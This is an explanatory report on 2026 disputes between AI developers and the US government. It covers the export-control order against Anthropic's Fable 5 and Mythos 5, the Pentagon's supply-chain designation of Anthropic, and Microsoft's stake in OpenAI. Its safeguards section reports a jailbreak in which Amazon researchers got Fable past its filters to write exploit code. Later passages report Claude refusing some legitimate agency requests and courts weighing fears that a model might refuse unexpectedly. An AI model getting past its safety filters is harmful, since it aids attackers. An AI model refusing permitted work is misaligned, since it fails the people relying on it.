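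*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Earlier controls had dealt mostly with chips. The Biden administration had briefly controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but its successor dropped that rule. Under the letter to Anthropic, the model itself was controlled technology, and letting someone use it over the internet was an export. The bureau had long held the opposite view of remote use. Mayer Brown cites three of its advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, which found that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls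 to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power.

Whether the order was lawful depends a good deal on what counts as Anthropic's export. The weights are the clearest candidate, but they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees. A model's answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might also count, since the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An article in Just Security argues more generally that outputs are a concern because an adversary who can get controlled information by asking a model for it doesn't need the weights.

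This theory fits the letter poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick named the models, not particular answers, and identified no controlled item that those answers would help to make. The essay also considers a possible government argument that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts software in machine-readable form, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, and the essay finds no reason to treat a model more strictly.

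The order also used a rule about the military intelligence services of listed countries to impose a ban on every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but found no precedent for a licence requirement this broad. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

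### Whether the safeguards had failed

Anthropic gave its fullest account of the jailbreak on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Fable's filters should have blocked this, so the safeguards did fail in a limited sense. Anthropic argued that the failure was harmless. It had deliberately set the filters to refuse many innocent requests as a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that got past the outermost filters would still give an attacker little of use. Anthropic believed that Amazon had not got beyond this margin.

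Sacks thought the breach was much more serious and said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". One test of this is whether Fable gave the researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If so, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale.

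Outside support for Anthropic's position is limited but consistent. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, and she thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, later named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. CAISI's opinion isn't conclusive, since strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap and CAISI may have formed its opinion only after the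 order.

Anthropic's account also became less reassuring over time. On 12 June the company said that a demonstration had found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention until 30 June that the demonstration had also produced code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic's tests suggest that the omission made little practical difference, but someone who read only the first statement would have thought that Fable had only found flaws.

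The company said on 12 June that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It had seen a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it could argue over the substance, but it had to guess whether it was answering the right allegation.

The two sides also disagreed about how good safeguards have to be. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic wanted the government to judge a jailbreak by the harm it made possible, but conceded in *Redeploying Fable 5* that developers had no agreed way to measure that harm and governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

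### Amazon's warning

Anthropic's post shows that the report came from Amazon. GeekWire reports that Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more. How the report reached the government is less certain, because the accounts rely on unnamed sources. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Andy Jassy, its chief executive, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He did so that day and said he was also worried about other developers' models. By this account, Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding. Axios reports that Amazon phoned officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called.

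Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. When Kessler appeared before a House committee in July, he declined to confirm Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The call could still have prompted that evaluation, in which case the government would have had about a day to carry it out.

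Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". A simple commercial motive seems unlikely, because Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and had a lot to lose from a ban on its best products. Amazon is also a large cloud provider with its own systems to protect. The government had taken part in testing Fable before launch but acted only after an outside company found the problem. An investor could alert officials in private, and Anthropic's customers and the public had no way of knowing what it had told them.

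### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, waiving the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to the public on 1 July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates the reopening to 30 June, but according to Anthropic's post, that was the day the controls ended.

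Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter with the government's help. By Anthropic's own figures, the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Within days of Fable's return, users complained that it had become more restrictive, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board.

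The company also made four commitments:

- It will give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to work with them.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the repairs.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
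- It will work towards a shared but voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. If Anthropic's description of Amazon's finding is accurate, the finding would presumably score low on the first criterion. If governments adopted the scale, they would be accepting much of Anthropic's argument from June.

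It is unclear how binding the commitments are. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models, but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's post does not specify which promises the department required or what would happen if the company broke one. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A licensing authority might describe its work the same way, although the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary scheme.

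On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

### The order as a form of accountability

In Bovens's terms, the letter was an act of control, but the phone calls before it came closer to accountability. Amodei spoke to about six senior officials in three calls, according to a Politico report relayed by Digital Today. He could argue his case, but they had not shown him their evidence in writing. The new filter took about two weeks of joint work, so Anthropic could hardly have repaired the model in 90 minutes, and the demand to fix or withdraw Fable was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

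The letter gave no reasons beyond its legal citations. It explained how to apply for a licence but set no standard that a safer version of Fable would have to meet. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but did not say how that level would be determined.

No court reviewed the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Traders Union reported that Anthropic did not join the suit and referred to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Legion dropped the case once the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic may well have judged that it would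 get Fable back sooner by negotiating than by suing, particularly since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the government in court over military use of its models.

Officials defended the order as an emergency measure. If Fable could really give strangers the abilities of Mythos, weeks of public consultation would have given attackers time to use them, whereas an "is informed" letter takes effect at once. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. There was also a reason for secrecy, since a detailed public account of the jailbreak could have taught others to repeat it. The law firm Steptoe noted that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

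This explains why officials might keep details from the public, but not why they would keep them from Anthropic, which had to make the repair. The use of export law is also hard to defend on safety grounds. On paper, the order let every American use Fable, including criminals, and it kept the model from them only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The Transformer article argues that the government knew this and used export law to impose a general ban. It says that dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but objects that officials acted after the launch, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, against a company they were already feuding with.

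Security specialists led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation called it "not well thought-out" because it hit allies as well as adversaries (Reuters, carried as Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026). An article in Lawfare describes a loss of trust among foreign users that outlasted the ban, with a Japanese lab advertising its new model as free from the risk of export controls.

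The government's haste is harder to excuse because it did not explain itself afterwards. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

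Kessler said at the July hearing that there had been no interagency review because a letter of this kind did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

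## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who decides how a model may be used

When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026, the company had already been suing the Department of Defense for three months. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic would not permit its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its contracts. It made the designation under two statutes, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

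### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work. That July the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the relationship is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

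Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not at first treat these limits as a danger. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and it identified no supply-chain risk until March 2026.

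Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and they didn't affect the model's answers. Outsiders usually have to ask a developer for records of what its models have done, but here the department held the records, and Anthropic had to trust it to keep its promise to follow the policy.

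### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

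Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave, which is an unusual thing for a developer to tell a customer about its own product. On surveillance, he argued partly that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is an opinion about what the law ought to forbid, and an official could accept everything Amodei said about Claude's reliability and still object to a supplier imposing limits that the law does not.

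On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so rival developers that wanted military work faced the same demand as Anthropic. In February he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and who "would never hold any veto power". He was negotiating at the time, so his statement is weak evidence of what each rival had signed.

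OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". His description suggests that OpenAI accepted the department's terms with some technical protections attached. But he had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge of those protections. Employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a brief listed on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

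Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he wrote that some uses were beyond what today's technology could do safely. He had also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

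### Two designations

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this applied even to businesses with no role in military technology, such as a caterer at an army base.

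Michael gave the reasoning afterwards, in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown as Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an "approval role" in operations, and then behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

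Anthropic received two notices that day, each under a different statute. Congress wrote the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had exposed the Pentagon to attacks through its suppliers. The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two have similar wording, but the outcome of the litigation depended on the differences between them.

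| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
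| Safeguards before exclusion | Consultation, a written determination, and an explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on 25 September |

Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a supplier excluded under the 2018 act petitions the D.C. Circuit directly and has 60 days to do so. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March.

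### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin provisionally blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, and in August she ruled against them permanently. She did not dispute the department's right to choose its AI supplier, but she objected to everything it had done beyond that.

The statutory question was whether Anthropic presented a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin read those words as aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly for months. The government had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin thought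 that if distrust were enough, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult.

She reviewed the episodes meant to justify the distrust. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned to a software vendor the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

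Michael explained in a later declaration that the "approval role" was an offer Anthropic made at a meeting in December, when it said the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. His worry is easiest to understand here, because a commander who needs a company's permission during an operation depends on whoever answers the call. But the offer would have loosened a ban the department had already been working under, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

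Hegseth had also skipped steps. He declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. One obvious alternative was to use normal procurement rules to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the wider boycott in Hegseth's post, but he never withdrew the post. They had earlier told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

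For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Lin found the motive in the officials' own words and in the timing. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", Michael's memo counted press statements among the reasons the risk had grown, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly refused.

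The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking out. This is its best argument, since the company had campaigned on AI safety for years without being punished, and the trouble began only when it turned down the clause. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years without alarming anyone. She also pointed to a government filing that described a fear of secret tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", so signing the clause would not have removed the fear. Other government conduct looked inconsistent with a real belief in sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential only days before he declared it a threat, and in April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model.

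Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before it takes certain interests away. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. If the department had shown Anthropic Michael's memo first, the company could have corrected the mistaken belief about remote access. Lin saw no emergency that excused the omission. Anthropic lost only a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

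### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington had seemed more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

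Anthropic argued that because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list about sabotage and malice, it should cover only conduct of that kind. The majority disagreed. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Katsas did not think "manipulate" always implied a bad motive, and that he counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating its design and operation. He took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", in a passage that Anthropic later quoted back at the court. On that reading, a supplier's reasons for building in a restriction are irrelevant.

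Section 3252 refers to an adversary, who has to be hostile in some sense, but section 4713 refers to "any person", which can include a loyal American company acting in good faith. Katsas said at the May hearing that there was no doubt Anthropic was a "good corporate citizen", according to Courthouse News. That description would strongly support Anthropic's case under section 3252, but it made no difference under section 4713. The majority could therefore accept Lin's reading of section 3252 and still rule against Anthropic, as Mondaq points out in an article for contractors.

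This reading could cover every developer, because training a model means arranging how it operates. Separating a risky supplier from an ordinary one therefore requires another criterion. Another article in The National Law Review identifies it as the chance that the supplier will limit a function the government believes it needs. That criterion depends heavily on the government's opinion of its own needs.

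#### The evidence

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, almost certainly the disease-control episode, and on the dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Its central inference, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, was that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

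Lin had considered the same two episodes and found almost no reason to suspect sabotage. Katsas gave them more weight partly because his court was asking a different question. He needed only a reason to fear that Claude might refuse at a bad moment, and an innocent refusal is some evidence of that. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which could happen without anyone wishing the military harm.

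The inference still has gaps. A refusal by the commercial model is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which the department had tested itself. The two disputed limits were in the usage policy, so the majority had to suppose that Anthropic would train them, or something like them, into a later model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the court for treating it as enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, even though the government had dropped its claim about tampering with deployed models. On the facts before Lin, an update meant an entirely new model, which the department would test and could decline to install.

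Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the hearing that if the worry was about hidden limits in future versions, the less intrusive answer was not to buy them. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable". Both remarks are fair, but they apply equally to the models that would replace Claude. The majority accepted that immediate exclusion was the only reasonable option.

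#### Speech and the skipped procedure

Katsas agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the department had acted against the company, but he found no causal connection between the two. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, which it may do to any supplier. In an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the same panel had likewise called a refusal by Anthropic "the impetus for the determination".

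The two courts reviewed somewhat different acts. Lin's case included the social media posts as government actions in their own right, and they contain the most openly hostile language. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the formal exclusion. But both cases rested on the same events and record, and Michael's memo lists the contract terms first among the reasons for the increased risk, along with Anthropic's conduct in the press. The evidence fits a mixture of motives better than either court's account. With mixed motives, the outcome depends on who has to prove what would have happened if Amodei had kept quiet.

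The department had not given Anthropic the advance notice that the 2018 act requires. The majority called this a harmless error because Anthropic's later objections had changed nothing, so an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The docket shows that the department answered Anthropic's request for reconsideration only on 4 June, two weeks after the judges had heard the case. The majority's reasoning is somewhat circular. Hegseth had ended his post of 27 February with "This decision is final", and an official who has said that publicly is unlikely to be moved by a letter. A hearing beforehand is meant to reach him while he can still change his mind without embarrassment.

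The majority rejected the due process claim for related reasons. The department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the grounds for it, and had let the company contest it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the court accepted that the matter was urgent, noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute. The court also gave little weight to the government's continued use of Claude Gov and work with Anthropic, which it described as limited.

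#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the act. In her view, it requires the same malicious intent as section 3252, because Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She described the choice a contractor would now face as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

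Her reading explains why the statute mentions malice at all. If any act of arranging or controlling a product counts, Congress did not need to list sabotage and malicious functions. The majority can answer that the list also includes extracting data, which a supplier might do for ordinary commercial reasons, and that "any person" is an odd phrase for a law confined to enemies.

### What remains in force

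Anthropic won the broader case but lost the one that matters most to its defence business. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the government-wide ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, so civilian agencies may use Claude. Under section 4713, however, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Mondaq advises that contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that even then the ban applies only to their work on the contract.

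The department seems to want broader restrictions. Steptoe reports that the department has suggested contractors cannot use Claude on certain systems even for unrelated work, which may exceed its authority. As of mid-October, the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which it must do for the exclusion to apply broadly. Before the rulings, Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The surviving restrictions are narrower, so the loss should be smaller.

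On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also challenges the rulings on notice, due process and retaliation. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. The petition was still pending then. Full courts seldom grant such requests, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

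The government had also appealed Lin's provisional March order. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If either side takes the dispute to the Supreme Court, the justices will have two statutes and two readings of the same facts to consider, but no direct disagreement about what either statute means.

### Refusing a sale and limiting a use

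A supplier that dislikes a customer's plans can decline the sale, or it can sell the product and keep a say in how the customer uses it. Amodei offered the first option when he proposed to help the department replace Claude. Hegseth objected to the second, which he called an attempt "to seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington, makes the department's case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

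Neither court required Anthropic to sell or the department to buy. But after the D.C. ruling, a company that turns down the Pentagon's terms may now lose its place in other companies' defence work as well as the contract itself, even when those companies were content with its terms. The majority's reasoning concerns products that the department already relies on, directly or through contractors, so a developer that had never sold to the military might be safer. However, a developer can't always control whether a contractor builds its model into something the Pentagon buys.

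The rulings leave some questions about limits on use unsettled. Lin read section 3252 to mean that a limit the supplier states openly is not sabotage. Under section 4713, the department may exclude a supplier that is prepared to enforce its limits through training. The D.C. Circuit did not hold that such limits are unlawful or that a developer must remove them. It is also unclear how the court would treat a limit that existed only in a contract and that the supplier could not build into the product, because Katsas's key sentence depends on Anthropic being able to train Claude to refuse. Mondaq reads the decision more broadly and warns that contractual restrictions alone could justify exclusion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same logic would apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill.

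Neither case required a decision on whether Amodei was right about autonomous weapons. The department argued that the military had the authority to decide, not that Claude was reliable enough for such weapons, so it could win without answering the safety claim. Lin opened her March ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, by observing that the case touched on "an important public debate". Neither court's final ruling resolved that debate.

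The courts also did not have to rule on Hegseth's other threat, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that the company would have had a constitutional defence, because satisfying the Pentagon would have required it to create new models that would carry out surveillance and run autonomous weapons. Özden relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites that expressed a message she rejected. The argument is strongest if the limits are part of how Claude behaves, as Katsas assumed. If they were only terms in a contract, as Lin found, the department needed Anthropic to agree to different terms rather than create a new model, which would be harder to call compelled speech.

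## OpenAI, Microsoft and the owners' say over safety

The Pentagon was a customer and could take its business elsewhere, whereas an investor has money tied up in what the developer does next. Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing large investor, earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) points out that this is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising. Some people expect such a large owner to make a developer more careful, because it has a long-established reputation to protect and its own regulators to answer to. Others expect it to push for quicker releases. Its influence in either direction depends on how much Microsoft can make OpenAI do, which has changed several times.

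### The 49% stake

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up what it called a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit, so that investors could earn a return up to a limit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later. News reports, such as Fortune (2025), tend to give the total as more than $13 billion. According to Microsoft's annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026), it has promised $13.0 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of that by 30 June 2026.

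Articles about the partnership often put Microsoft's holding in OpenAI at 49%. The figure comes from January 2023 press reports about an investment of around $10 billion. According to those reports, Microsoft would take 75% of the capped-profit company's profits until it had recovered its money, and would then hold 49%. This was a share of future profits and brought no votes on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the whole organization. When British regulators began asking about the partnership in December 2023, Microsoft said that it did not own any portion of OpenAI and was simply entitled to a share of profit distributions.

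Microsoft hoped those distributions would be large. Its target was a $92 billion return, roughly seven times what it had invested, according to planning documents from early 2023 described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The documents came out in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that the investments had gone well "because we took the risk".

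### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no vote on the board and, by most accounts, only minutes of warning. Three days later Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would join Microsoft to run a new research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft then got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

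The evidence is mixed for the common account that commercial interests overrode safety. According to OpenAI, the law firm it hired to review the affair concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell some of their shares. The crisis is better evidence about control of the company. The nonprofit had all the votes and still lost, partly because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and plenty of computing power, and had a licence to the technology they had been building.

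### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI later decided that the capped-profit structure made it too hard to raise money. Its first plan, in December 2024, would have separated the nonprofit from the business altogether and left the nonprofit to run charitable projects. These projects had no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed the company to reconsider.

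In the version they accepted, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Microsoft (2025) put its share at about 27%, worth some $135 billion, and said it would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. OpenAI gave the Foundation's share as 26%, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also promised $25 billion for health and AI safety (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025).

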